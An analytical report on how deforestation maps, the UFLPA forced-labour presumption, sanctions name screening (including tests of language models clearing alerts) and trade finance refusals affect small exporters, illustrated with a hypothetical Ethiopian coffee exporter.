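Even a good map is likely to produce false alerts when a shipment comes from many farms. Van Noordwijk and colleagues calculate that if the map is right about each location 85 percent of the time, a shipment from ten independent locations has an 80 percent chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.85¹⁰). One statement can list up to a thousand locations.

Dembi Ridge has 300 farms. With an error rate of 1 percent per farm, the chance of at least one false alert would be 95 percent, against 1 percent for an estate with a single boundary. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but neighbouring farms look alike, so a map tends to get them all right or all wrong. This clustering makes a shipment with no false alerts more likely, but when errors do occur, they may affect a whole valley.

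Dembi Ridge can usually save the order if it leaves out the flagged farms before mixing the beans. At an error rate of 10 percent, it would drop about 30 families who had done nothing wrong. The exporter keeps its customer, and farmers who never had contact with the roaster bear the loss.

### Who has coordinates and what they cost

Location records are still incomplete. The association of Honduran coffee exporters told Mongabay that it had coordinates for only half of its 44,200 farms. Cocoa companies have got further. BakeryandSnacks' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) reports that participating companies traced 83 percent of their cocoa in Ghana and 82 percent in Côte d'Ivoire to individual plots in 2023. These companies are large buyers that have worked on traceability for years, and the figures leave out cocoa sold to other buyers.

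Many growers have not heard of the law. In COSA's survey of 1,444 Honduran coffee growers, 29 percent knew nothing about it, and the share was 89 percent in the department of El Paraíso. Half of the sample came from groups that were already getting help with compliance, so the national share who don't know about the law is probably higher. Another study, which Mongabay saw, found only 44 percent of growers were aware of it.

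Solidaridad's adviser puts the cost of mapping a 7-hectare farm and checking the data at $22.50. At that price, Dembi Ridge would pay $6,750 for 300 farms, or 5.6 percent of the value of one container. The actual cost should be lower, because its farms are far smaller and each can be mapped with a single point. COSA and AidData found that errors in drawing boundaries made little difference to the deforestation result, so a phone is probably good enough. Most of the cost comes in the first year, although the roaster needs up-to-date checks for later harvests.

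Whoever pays to record a farm's coordinates tends to keep the data. Fredy Pastrana, a small independent grower in Honduras, told Mongabay that exporters offer to map his land but then own the data, which makes it hard to switch to a buyer with a better price. His farm would be better documented, but only one buyer could use the data.

So far there are only predictions that buyers will move to larger farms. The German researchers in Mexico fear this shift, as do staff at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, who expect some buyers to avoid whole regions. Importers may well react early, as German companies seem to have done when they expected a supply chain law. Honduras would be a good place to check for the shift, since about half its coffee goes to the EU. If exporters bought less from very small farms for European orders but not for American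 ones, the regulation would be the likely cause. The head of the exporters' association expects some exporters to comply and others to sell to Asia and the United States.

### Shared maps and registers

Gallemore and colleagues argue that map errors should be fixed by starting with a global map, then building regional maps for each crop as a public good, and paying cooperatives and growers for their part in the work. The cocoa trade offers some support, since a World Cocoa Foundation report described by BakeryandSnacks found the national cocoa maps of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire more accurate than global ones. The Alliance has published about 100,000 dated ground points in Ghana and Vietnam that any mapmaker can use to train or test a model. In the European rehearsal, Brazil's public databases made its shipment the easiest to check for legality, which gives Brazilian exporters an advantage over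 competitors from countries without such databases.

Registers of individual farms have had more trouble. The Honduran coffee institute built an app that produced 30,000 data points, of which only 10 percent were usable. A shared platform with the exporters also failed. The institute blames companies that would not give competitors data they had paid for, while the exporters say the institute could not guarantee confidentiality. Both explanations are plausible, and better software would not fix either problem.

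The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Honduran coffee shipment first to align with Europe's upcoming deforestation rules* describes a smaller scheme that did work, in which an open-source platform helped hundreds of growers send 20.7 tonnes, roughly one container, to Europe. Solidaridad and the coffee institute plan to enrol and train about 10,000 association and cooperative members for free. Only a third of Honduran growers belong to such a group, so the independent ones, who already get the least help, would miss out.

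### Real clearing and the cost of proof

Coffee growing has destroyed about 130,000 hectares of forest a year over two decades, according to Mongabay's *Coffee agroforestry promises a path to EUDR compliance, but challenges remain* (2024). Patel reports in *Grounds for Relief?* that a study by Singh and Persson in *Nature Food* attributes only about 1 percent of deforestation driven by agriculture to coffee.

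Exempting small farms would leave out much of the land where forest could be cleared. *Small-scale farmers critical to curbing deforestation linked to forest-risk commodities* estimates that farms under 2 hectares grow 53 percent of the coffee, 60 percent of the cocoa and 91 percent of the rubber produced in forested landscapes. These figures measure where crops are grown, not how much forest the farms clear.

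The better argument for small producers is that buyers should check flagged farms before dropping them. In COSA's survey, about 96 percent of growers said that their coffee area had not changed since 2021, and those who had expanded mostly used land that was already farmed or lying fallow, or bought or inherited plots. Suppose that one farm in 100 has cleared forest, and that a tool always catches it but also flags 10 percent of the others. The tool would flag about 11 farms, 10 of them wrongly. If the buyer dropped all 11, it would harm 10 sound growers to avoid one offender. Sending someone with a phone to photograph the coffee trees on those farms may well show that the 10 were wrongly flagged, and the European authorities have indicated that they would consider such evidence.

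The law contributes to this exclusion by requiring proof for every plot, and the software contributes by producing the 10 false alerts. The buyer chooses to skip the 11 visits. For coffee, I think the regulation is defensible if buyers or governments pay for those visits, and hard to defend if growers have to.

### The American presumption about Xinjiang

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), in force since June 2022, US customs presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour, and bars it from the country. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Statistics Show Strong Enforcement of UFLPA, But Importer Compliance Programs Work*, the act sets no minimum share of Xinjiang content, so a little Xinjiang cotton in a Vietnamese shirt is enough to have it barred.

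An importer can respond by showing that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the act doesn't apply. Or it can admit the connection and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the goods were made without forced labor. For this second option, it must also have followed the government's guidance and answered all its questions. Reliable audits in Xinjiang are close to impossible, so importers generally try to show that there is no connection. To do so, they need records of orders, payments and production for every stage back to the raw material. A small shirt maker cannot produce these records if it buys thread from a trader who mixes batches from several mills.

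Customs now releases a smaller share of the shipments it detains. By 2023, it had detained 5,346 shipments and released 38 percent of them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Updated Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Stats Released*. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in fiscal year 2025 and eventually released about 6.5 percent. Holland & Knight (2026) counts 17,651 shipments detained from the start of that fiscal year to April 2026, of which customs refused 10,959.

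These totals don't form a single series. GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* explains that customs changed its method in January 2026 and now counts each import transaction separately. The average value fell from about $337,000 in the 2023 figures to about $16,700 in the latest ones. Some of that fall comes from the new method, but Troutman Pepper Locke also sees a shift towards large numbers of cheaper items such as car parts. If a tracing file costs $10,000, an importer might pay for it to get a $337,000 shipment released but would probably abandon one worth $16,700. Customs would record the abandoned shipment as a refusal, so a low release rate could reflect accurate targeting or proof that costs too much to be worthwhile.

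Customs also publishes detentions by country of origin. In the act's early years, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand accounted for most of the value of detained shipments, largely because of solar panels. Users can filter the public data by industry and product but not by the exporter's size, so the data can't show whether small firms in those countries lose more shipments than large ones.

Customs uses commercial supply-chain mapping software, including Altana's, along with tips and its own analysis, to choose which shipments to stop. The public figures don't show which detentions began with a software alert. These maps usually link companies, not goods, so the software might correctly show that a shirt maker's thread trader deals with a listed mill even though the shirts contain nothing from that mill. The presumption then leaves the importer to prove that they don't.

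The presumption makes sense for goods from Xinjiang itself, where the alleged abuse is grave and inspectors cannot check conditions. It is harder to justify for a small factory in a third country, which has no influence over the cotton trade and often cannot trace the cotton it uses.

### The EU's forced labour regulation

From 14 December 2027 the EU will ban the sale, import and export of any product made with forced labour at any stage, wherever it comes from. Authorities have to establish the forced labour themselves, because the regulation contains no presumption of it. The European Commission will lead investigations outside the EU. If a company withholds information, authorities may decide on the facts available.

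The EU law should be easier on small firms with few records than the American act is, because a missing invoice alone would not keep their goods out. But the Commission must run a public database of regions and products at risk of forced labour, which authorities will use to decide where to investigate. Screening companies could use the same database in their scores, and a sound firm in a listed region would then get a worse grade before anyone had investigated it.

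## Sanctions screening and false matches

Dembi Ridge could trace every bag of its coffee to a legal farm and still wait weeks for payment because its owner's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Governments and the United Nations publish these lists, and a bank that finds a true match must stop the payment. But the bank usually decides how similar two names must be before it stops a payment, and it knows that regulators fine banks for missed matches.

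### From a name to an alert

Banks screen clients and payments separately. *Sanctions Screening*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires a bank to check clients before it opens an account and at least daily afterwards, and to check every payment before the money moves. For trade, the names to check include the exporter and importer, the banks, the insurer, the freight forwarder, the ship, its owner and its captain. A $2,000 trial order involves about a dozen names, roughly as many as a container of coffee.

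The software first capitalizes each name, removes punctuation and treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. It may also sort the words alphabetically, so that "Yusuf, Mohammed" and "Mohammed Yusuf" become identical. Names in Arabic, Amharic or Cyrillic script also need converting into Latin letters, which a clerk has often done years before the bank sees the name.

Next, the software scores how similar the name is to each name on the list. A common measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Turning MOHAMED HASSAN into MOHAMMED HASAN takes two edits, adding an M and deleting an S. Both names have 14 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. This pair triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.90.

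The spelling on a document can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the sanctions list contains the name MOHAMED YUSUF. The owner of Dembi Ridge scores 0.93 under the spelling in his passport, MOHAMMED YUSUF, but only 0.846 under the spelling on his trading licence, MEHAMED YESUF. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank would stop him only if the clerk had copied his name from the passport.

No threshold avoids both false matches and missed ones. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, built a small screening program and tested it on 350 entries. In one version, raising the threshold from 85 to 90 out of 100 increased the share of correct decisions from 39 to 57 percent, but it also let through a listed company, Roshan Shirkat, which scored 89.79.

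An analyst then reviews the alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), a study by a researcher at a Turkish bank, sets out a typical policy for this step. The analyst may clear the customer only if the birth dates conflict or the names are clearly different. A different spelling or word order doesn't count as a different name, and a different nationality isn't enough to clear the customer. All other alerts go to a more senior investigator.

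If the review finds that the match is false, the bank releases the payment. If the payment would break a sanctions rule but doesn't involve property that the bank must freeze, the bank rejects it and the money goes back to the sender. If the match is true, the bank blocks the money, which stays frozen until the authorities allow its release.

### Why most alerts are false

People on sanctions lists are so rare that even a good screen produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank screens a million names, of which 10 belong to people on the list, and the software flags 1 percent of all names. Even if the 10,000 alerts include all 10 true matches, the other 9,990, or 99.9 percent, are false. To bring the false share down to 90 percent, the software would have to find all 10 while flagging only 100 names, or one in 10,000.

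The widely quoted false-positive rates of 90 to 95 percent are mostly industry claims. Kim and Yang take their figure of over 90 percent from earlier publications. In a case study of a large American bank, Sayari (2026), which has a commercial interest in the problem being large, reports that analysts spent up to 95 percent of their time on false positives, which is not the same as the share of alerts that are false. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* acknowledges that businesses often spend significant resources on potential false positives but gives no rate. A rate above 90 percent is quite believable arithmetically, though it depends heavily on how many of a bank's clients are actually listed.

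This rate matters most to the bank, which pays the analysts. An exporter cares more about the chance that its own payment stops. If a shipment involves a dozen unrelated names, each with a 1 percent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²). The roaster's bank, the exporter's bank and any bank between them may also use different software and thresholds, so a name that passes at one bank can raise an alert at the next.

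### Names and firms that come up more often

Common names produce more false matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. One is from Lahore and the other from Attock, and they have different fathers and national identity numbers. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, near the maximum. An innocent third Khalid Mehmood would probably score about as high against both of them. Ethiopian names have a similar problem because most Ethiopians use their father's first name as their second name, so both names come from the same stock of common first names.

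Transliteration increases the number of false matches. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so each clerk who writes an Arabic name in Latin letters supplies them by ear. A person on a sanctions list may therefore have many recorded spellings, any of which can resemble an innocent customer's name.

False matches are harder to rule out when details such as a birth date are missing. Kim and Yang's program scores each comparison out of 100 and uses an alert threshold of 87.5. For people, the name is worth up to 70 points, the birth date 15, and the city and country of birth 7.5 each. A man with exactly the same name and birth country as a listed man, but a different birth date and city, gets 77.5 points and no alert. For organisations, the name is worth up to 80 points and the country 20, so a firm in the same country as a listed firm triggers an alert if its name is about 84 percent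 similar. The program flagged few of the innocent people but most of the innocent organisations, which Kim and Yang attribute to the smaller number of details for organisations.

A company number could distinguish a firm from others with similar names, as a birth date does for a person, but only if the sanctions list also includes the number. Some government entries have so few details that nobody can screen them properly, and the US Treasury has begun to remove old ones. The first round took 76 entries off its main list, including some people listed more than 10 years earlier without enough identifying details. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, from July 2026, reports another 84 removals and better details, such as birth dates and identity numbers, for 22 entries. These changes help people and firms with the same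 names. However, the Treasury added more than 3,000 names in 2024, up from 880 in 2017, so the two rounds together removed less than three weeks' worth of new names at the 2024 rate.

Huyut compared missed matches, rather than false ones, by name origin. The test took people from the British and EU sanctions lists and invented customer records for them, using the spellings a Turkish bank would record. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found all of the listed people under their exact names. With Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, it found 90.5 percent of those with Cyrillic names but only 69 percent of those with Arabic-origin names. Adding a tool that compares numerical representations of names instead of letters raised the figure for Arabic-origin names to 74 percent.

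To catch the missed 26 percent, a bank has to lower its threshold or add more spellings, and either step will flag more innocent customers with names of the same origin. Huyut doesn't break down false alerts by origin, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The closest measurement of false matches comes from *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), which linked American doctoral graduates to author records on scientific papers. For people whose names a model classified as East Asian, only about 6 percent of the candidate links found by name were correct, a particularly low rate. The researchers think this is because many East Asians share the same names and the names have a similar structure. Sanctions software compares names with a much shorter list, so the 6 percent figure doesn't apply to it, but shared and similar names probably cause false matches there too.

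Risk settings can widen such differences. The UAE guidance advises banks to adjust their matching to the risk, so that software in a higher-risk area with many transactions picks up close variants of names. If a bank rates trade with Ethiopia as riskier than trade with Denmark, its software may match the name of Mohammed Yusuf of Dembi Ridge more loosely than that of a Mohammed Yusuf who exports from Aarhus.

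### Firms caught through their owners

A firm can fall under sanctions without appearing on any list. The US Treasury has long applied a "50% Rule", which extends sanctions to firms at least half owned by listed persons. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a similar rule for its export controls, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the department's export control agency, the rule counts indirect ownership and adds up the shares of several listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of an exporter and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the exporter. It also covers the exporter if a listed company owns half of a trading house that owns half of the exporter, although the listed company's effective share is only a quarter.

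The department suspended the export control rule for a year as part of an agreement with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The Treasury's rule still applies. The UAE's version covers firms that a listed person mainly or fully owns or controls. Under the guidance, banks are to draw up their own lists of such firms from their research and from negative press coverage.

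Fuzzy matching on a firm's name can't reveal that a listed person owns it, so the bank has to know who the owners are. Dembi Ridge may have only a stamped paper in Amharic as proof of ownership, and if Yusuf's cousin owns 40 percent, the bank needs reliable details about him as well. The rule requires the bank to avoid firms owned by listed persons. It doesn't require the bank to refuse a firm because its owners are hard to look up, but refusing may be cheaper than getting the paper translated.

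### Fines for missed matches

The consequences of a missed match are easiest to see in regulators' notices. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes how Bank of Scotland opened an account for a man on the UK's Russia sanctions list in February 2023. Compared with the list, his British passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in his first name, no middle name, and one changed letter in his surname. The sanctions software raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.

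A separate check for politicians and other prominent people did flag him the next day, because it used a commercial list that included his other spelling. An employee reviewed the alert two weeks later, identified him, and wrongly concluded that he was no longer on the British list. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, about twice the value of the payments. It would have been £320,000 if the bank's parent company had not reported the case itself.

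OFSI acknowledged that no rule requires a bank to buy a commercial list of spellings, but it thought it reasonable to expect banks with more exposure to sanctions to expand their lists in some way. It counted the lack of a commercial list against the bank. Other banks are likely to add spellings in response, which will catch more listed Russians and stop more innocent people with similar names.

Fines for wider failures are much larger. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank almost £29 million after the bank discovered that its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. Part of the fine was for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Companies other than banks pay too. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the American school IMG Academy agreed to pay $1.72 million over 89 apparent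 violations, after it took tuition payments from people on the US list who had ties to a Mexican drug cartel. The school had their full names but did not screen them, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*.

None of these penalties was for stopping an innocent customer. As in the buyer's formula, fines reduce the amount of risk a bank will accept. The exporter bears most of the cost of a false alert but has no part in setting the threshold.

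### Tests of language models and other machine learning

Software that can tell a respelled name from a different name would ease this conflict, and researchers have tested several kinds. Kim and Yang published an early result, before banks could easily use language models for this purpose. They tested their program on 50 listed people and organisations and 450 innocent ones, 100 of which they had designed to resemble listed ones. When machine learning set the weights for the name, birth date and other details, the program no longer missed any listed name, but it flagged more innocent ones. Kim and Yang considered this an improvement because missed matches are so serious.

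Smith and colleagues used a much larger set, 755,540 pairs of records that analysts at the data provider OpenSanctions had mostly judged by hand. Each program or model had to decide whether the two records in a pair referred to the same person or organisation. The pairs were hard to judge because a first search had already removed records with nothing in common. Most of the language models wrongly matched far fewer pairs than the rule-based program. They typically erred by missing the same name in another script or by treating a birth date that was off by a day as proof of a different person.

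Huyut's study comes closest to an analyst's job. Huyut ran 12,200 invented customers through fuzzy matching software, then had three language models review the alerts under the bank policy described above. The models were compared with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the birth dates conflicted. Huyut had planned to call the models safe if they missed at most 2 percentage points more listed people than this rule. All three passed on the full test data but failed without 21 customers whose birth dates were faulty.

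| Test | Method | Listed names missed | Innocent names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yang | Fuzzy matching, usual weights | 12% | 36% |
| Kim and Yang | Fuzzy matching, weights from machine learning | 0% | 58% |
| Smith and colleagues | Rule-based program | 0.6% | 62% |
| Smith and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| Smith and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 3% |
| Huyut | Rule on birth dates | 0% | 18% |
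| Huyut | Three language models | 1.6–2.2% | 0.4–12.5% |

Only figures from the same study are comparable. For Smith and colleagues, the last two columns give the share of matching pairs that the method missed and the share of different pairs that it wrongly matched. Huyut's figures cover only customers whom fuzzy matching had already flagged and leave out the 21 faulty cases in the column for missed names.

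In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board compared language models with fuzzy matching on the names and addresses of organisations. The models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a model only for the doubtful ones. The data came from ten rich countries and excluded people's names because these have many transliterations. Allen and Hatfield note that the most common original languages on the American lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would screen a name like Mohammed Yusuf.

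Evidence from other scripts is less encouraging. Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested whether language models recognise the same person's name in Indian scripts. For Marathi, one general model was 25.8 percentage points less accurate than with Latin letters, while a model of similar size adapted to Indian languages was only 6.9 points less accurate. Training on the right languages seems to help a great deal, so a model that does well on Turkish or Russian names may not do equally well on Amharic ones.

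In Huyut's test, the most lenient model still flagged only 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers whom fuzzy matching had flagged. At that rate, the bank in the earlier example would have about 42 false alerts instead of 9,990. But the model also cleared 1.6 percent of the listed people, so the bank would have about a 15 percent chance of missing at least one of its 10 listed customers (1 − 0.984¹⁰). A bank that has read the Bank of Scotland notice may not accept this risk, although the notice also shows that human reviewers let listed people through. Huyut's test did not include human analysts for comparison.

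Huyut suggests it would be safer for a fixed rule to compare the birth dates and for the model to judge only the name. This would work well for Dembi Ridge if the bank had Yusuf's birth date and the list had his namesake's. Every listed person in the test had at least one recorded birth date, so the results don't show what happens to customers without one. Kim and Yang note that real screening often relies heavily on names because other details are missing.

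Cheaper reviews could also encourage banks to flag more possible matches. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that false positives cost little if no human has to read them. A bank might then lower its matching threshold, have a model clear most of the extra alerts within seconds, and send a person only those it can't resolve. Most exporters would notice no difference, but those with few details on file would make up a larger share of the cases sent to a person.

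### Delayed payments, refused payments and lost accounts

For Dembi Ridge, the mildest result of a false match is a delay. If the bank takes ten days to clear Yusuf's name and the firm pays 15 percent annual interest on its harvest loan, the delay costs about $490 on a $120,000 container. The firm can survive that once, but the name will look just as similar next time, and a bank that records its decision to clear him may not share it with the other banks or the shipping company. Allen and Hatfield confirm that manual reviews of false positives slow payments, but do not measure by how much.

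A refusal is worse, and how much worse depends on whether the bank rejects the payment or blocks it. After a rejection, the roaster gets its money back, still owes Dembi Ridge for the coffee, and can try another bank. If a bank blocks the money by mistake, neither side can use it, and Dembi Ridge has to prove that its owner is not the man on the sanctions list. For an exporter with 18 employees, one blocked payment for a container of coffee could leave farmers unpaid for months.

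Allen and Hatfield, Smith and colleagues, Kim and Yang, and Huyut all count decisions about names and do not track the payments, so their results can't show how often false matches lead to delays, refusals or closed accounts for small exporters. A bank could find out from its own records, because whether an honest exporter has a namesake on a list is largely a matter of luck. It could compare exporters of similar size in the same country, with equally common names. Those with listed namesakes would face the same laws and offer the bank the same profit as the others, so any extra delays, refusals or closed accounts among them would be the effect of name matching.

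A lost account is the hardest case to trace to a single alert. If each alert costs the bank $25 to review and all of Dembi Ridge's 20 payments a year raise one, the reviews cost $500 a year, which may be more than the bank earns from the firm. The bank could then close the account for commercial reasons without believing that Yusuf was the man on the list. The UAE guidance also tells banks to consider screening results when assessing a client's risk, for instance by bringing forward the client's next review. It mentions that banks keep internal lists of customers they have dropped over financial crime concerns and use them in later screening. A firm that loses its account over such concerns may therefore raise an alert under its own name when it applies again.

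## Trade finance refusals and the withdrawal of banks

An exporter that loses its bank account also loses the usual means of borrowing against an order. Firms with accounts can also be refused finance. In the latest global survey by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), banks refused 41 percent of small firms' requests for trade finance. Bankers mostly attributed refusals to weak credit and missing collateral, and less often to KYC checks. This is evidence against screening being the main barrier, although the survey covers only firms that had a bank and applied to it.

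### How a letter of credit works

Dembi Ridge has to trust a company in another country to pay it 90 days after the coffee has left. A letter of credit puts a bank's promise in place of the buyer's: the bank undertakes to pay if the exporter presents certain documents by a certain date, whatever happens to the buyer in the meantime. For the container of coffee it would work like this:

1. The roaster asks its German bank to issue a letter of credit for $120,000, payable 90 days after shipment. The bank checks that the roaster can repay it and screens the names of everyone in the deal, including Dembi Ridge.
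2. The German bank sends the letter to a bank in Ethiopia, which checks that it is genuine and passes it on. If the two banks have no relationship, a third bank has to stand between them.
3. Dembi Ridge shows the letter to its own bank and asks for a loan to pay the farmers at harvest.
4. It ships the coffee, collects the invoice, the bill of lading and whatever else the letter lists, and hands them to its bank, which forwards them to Germany.
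5. The German bank compares the documents with the letter. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce it has five banking days, and it looks only at the papers, never at the coffee. If something doesn't match, such as the shipping date, it can refuse to pay unless the roaster waives the error.
6. On day 90 the German bank sends the dollars to an account that the Ethiopian bank holds at a correspondent bank, meaning a bank that holds accounts for foreign banks. The Ethiopian bank then pays Dembi Ridge.

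Slides from ADB put the paperwork for one letter of credit at 20 parties and more than 100 pages.

KYC checks can stop the deal at almost any step, since each bank has to satisfy itself about its own client and screen the other parties. Credit scoring matters mainly at step 3. The letter makes the German bank responsible for payment only if Dembi Ridge ships, so the Ethiopian bank still has to judge an 18-person firm with unaudited accounts. After step 5 the firm is a much safer borrower, because it holds an accepted promise from a German bank, but it needed the cash earlier, for the harvest. Without a correspondent bank, steps 2 and 6 don't work.

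When Dembi Ridge instead buys a sorting machine from Italy, its Ethiopian bank makes the promise, and the Italian seller will probably want a better-known bank to confirm it, which means agreeing to pay even if the Ethiopian bank defaults. Bobillo Carballo and Arahuetes list the issuing bank's low credit rating and its country's risk among the main reasons why banks decline to confirm. Dembi Ridge could therefore fail to get the machine even if its own records are flawless.

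### Refusal rates in the ADB survey

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) surveys banks about every two years and estimates a "trade finance gap" from the value of the applications they reject. *ADB Global Trade Finance Gap Survey* (Pandey, Beck and colleagues, 2025), the ninth edition, which ADB released in January 2026, puts the gap at $2.5 trillion, or around 10 percent of world trade in goods. The more than 110 providers that took part may handle up to a third of the world's trade finance, though nobody knows the size of the whole market. The gap estimate uses data from 2023 and 2024, while the providers' opinions date from the first half of 2025.

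The $2.5 trillion does not measure mistaken refusals. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that banks may have sound economic reasons for rejecting some requests. A firm that one bank refused and another financed would presumably still add to the total.

Banks refused 41 percent of small firms' trade finance requests and 40 percent of those from large and mid-sized companies, according to Eco-Business' *Demand for trade finance to rise amid supply chain realignment*, which adds that the near-parity "requires more research". The survey had never found the two rates so close. In the 2019 edition, banks refused 45 percent of requests from small firms, 39 percent of those from mid-sized and large companies, and 17 percent of those from multinationals, according to GMA News' *$1.5-T global trade finance gap frustrating efforts to deliver crucial jobs*.

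Small firms' new refusal rate of 41 percent probably can't be compared with the 45 percent in the 2023 edition, although the trade publication GTR, in *Trade finance gap stabilises at US$2.5tn*, compares them as if the rate had fallen by four points. The 45 percent seems to be small firms' share of all refusals. EnterpriseAM reports that they made 38 percent of the applications that year and received 45 percent of the rejections. These shares imply that a small firm's request was about 1.3 times as likely to be refused as anyone else's (45/38 divided by 55/62). The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the 2021 edition, for which ADB's *Your Questions Answered* (2022) reports that small firms made 41 percent of applications and received 52 percent of rejections.

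| ADB edition | Published figures for small firms | Their chance of refusal compared with other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% of requests refused | 1.2 times that of mid-sized and large companies, 2.6 times that of multinationals |
| 2021 | 41% of applications, 52% of refusals | 1.6 times |
| 2023 | 38% of applications, 45% of refusals | 1.3 times |
| 2025 (released January 2026) | 41% of requests refused | About equal to that of large and mid-sized companies |

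The 2021 row is uncertain. ICC (2021) reported that small firms had 40 percent of the refusals in that edition, not 52. If they made 41 percent of the applications, the lower figure would mean that their share of refusals already about matched their share of applications in 2020. According to International Finance, their reported share of refusals also rose from 57 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in the 2017 edition. Banks are unlikely to have changed their lending that much in two years, so some of the rise probably comes from differences in which banks answered. The 2023 edition covered 137 banks and the latest about 110 providers.

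Near-parity is also a smaller change than it looks, since the gap with mid-sized and large companies was only six points in 2019. The gap with multinationals, which the headline comparison leaves out, was wide. The World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 2024 that banks rejected around half of small firms' applications and 7 percent of multinationals', GTR reports.

The 41 percent figure comes from a global survey, so it is not specific to poorer economies. The African Development Bank estimates that 37 percent of small firms' applications in Africa were refused between 2020 and 2024, according to GTR's *Africa’s trade finance gap tops US$74bn as banks retreat, AfDB warns*. That is slightly lower than the global rate, but the bank also found that small firms in Africa had a much lower approval rate than applicants in general.

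### Firms that never apply

A refusal rate can fall because banks refuse fewer firms or because refused firms give up. Suppose that 100 small firms apply for trade finance and banks refuse 45. If seven of those 45 don't apply the next year and banks treat the rest as before, 93 firms apply and banks refuse 38. The refusal rate falls from 45 to 41 percent, although banks finance the same 55 firms in both years.

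ADB also advises caution about its own result, because firms that were turned down in the past may have stopped applying, according to GTR's *Measures needed to close trade finance gap amid tariff upheaval, ADB says*. The bank cites African Development Bank research in Kenya and Tanzania, where around 17 percent of small and medium-sized firms needed trade finance but did not apply, because they feared rejection, could not meet the collateral requirements or did not know the process. A survey there by AfDB (2022) covered 804 firms as well as 58 commercial banks, so it could find firms that had not applied, which a survey of banks alone can't do.

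Loan approval rates can hide the difficulty small firms have in borrowing, as ordinary lending in Kenya shows. Cheruiyot, in *Discouraged borrowers and access to finance*, used World Bank survey data from 2018 and found that more than 90 percent of the small firms that applied for a loan got one. But roughly three-quarters of small firms had not applied, many of them despite a plausible need. Firms without audited accounts were significantly more likely to be short of credit. This fits the idea that sparse financial records make borrowing harder, though firms without audits may differ in other ways too.

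More than half of the firms in ADB's 2017 survey said they did not look for an alternative after a bank rejected a transaction, according to BIIA's *Asian Development survey suggests fintech digitization still not significantly impacting trade finance*.

West Africa has a low refusal rate but little trade finance. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, and the WTO surveyed banks in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal. These banks refused 21 percent of requests, about half the rate in ADB's global survey. Yet IFC's *Trade Finance in West Africa* estimates that trade finance supported only about 25 percent of the four countries' goods trade in 2021, compared with about 40 percent in published estimates for Africa and 60 to 80 percent in advanced economies. The share ranged from 15 percent in Senegal to 41 percent in Ghana.

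FERDI's *Supporting trade finance for trade expansion and diversification* reports that, in the same survey, larger banks refused 13 percent of requests and smaller banks 23 percent. Larger banks serve bigger clients with more collateral and longer credit histories, so the difference doesn't prove that they are more lenient. They also have more correspondents abroad, which is partly why the largest firms use them. A small exporter whose local bank offers no trade finance has nowhere to apply, so it never enters the statistics.

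The African Development Bank reports that Africa's trade finance gap shrank by nearly 10 percent between 2019 and 2024, and credits development banks, governments, export credit agencies and global banks. Over roughly the same period, the share of African trade that commercial banks handled fell from 40 to 23 percent. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore reflect firms that stopped applying for finance because they no longer had a bank to ask.

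### Why banks refuse

Surveys ask banks why they refused each request and what makes it hard for them to offer trade finance at all. Reports often confuse the two.

Know-your-customer (KYC) concerns seem to be a fairly minor cause of refusals. Serious ones accounted for about a tenth of refusals in the 2021 edition of ADB's trade finance survey. The share was close to a third in the 2017 edition, but that figure may include milder concerns, such as a missing document that nobody chased. Even so, KYC looks like one of the biggest obstacles that banks report. In 2019, 76 percent of banks named anti-money-laundering and KYC rules as a barrier, and nearly three-quarters did so in 2021. By 2023 the share had fallen to 54 percent, according to GTR's *Trade finance gap soars to US$2.5tn*.

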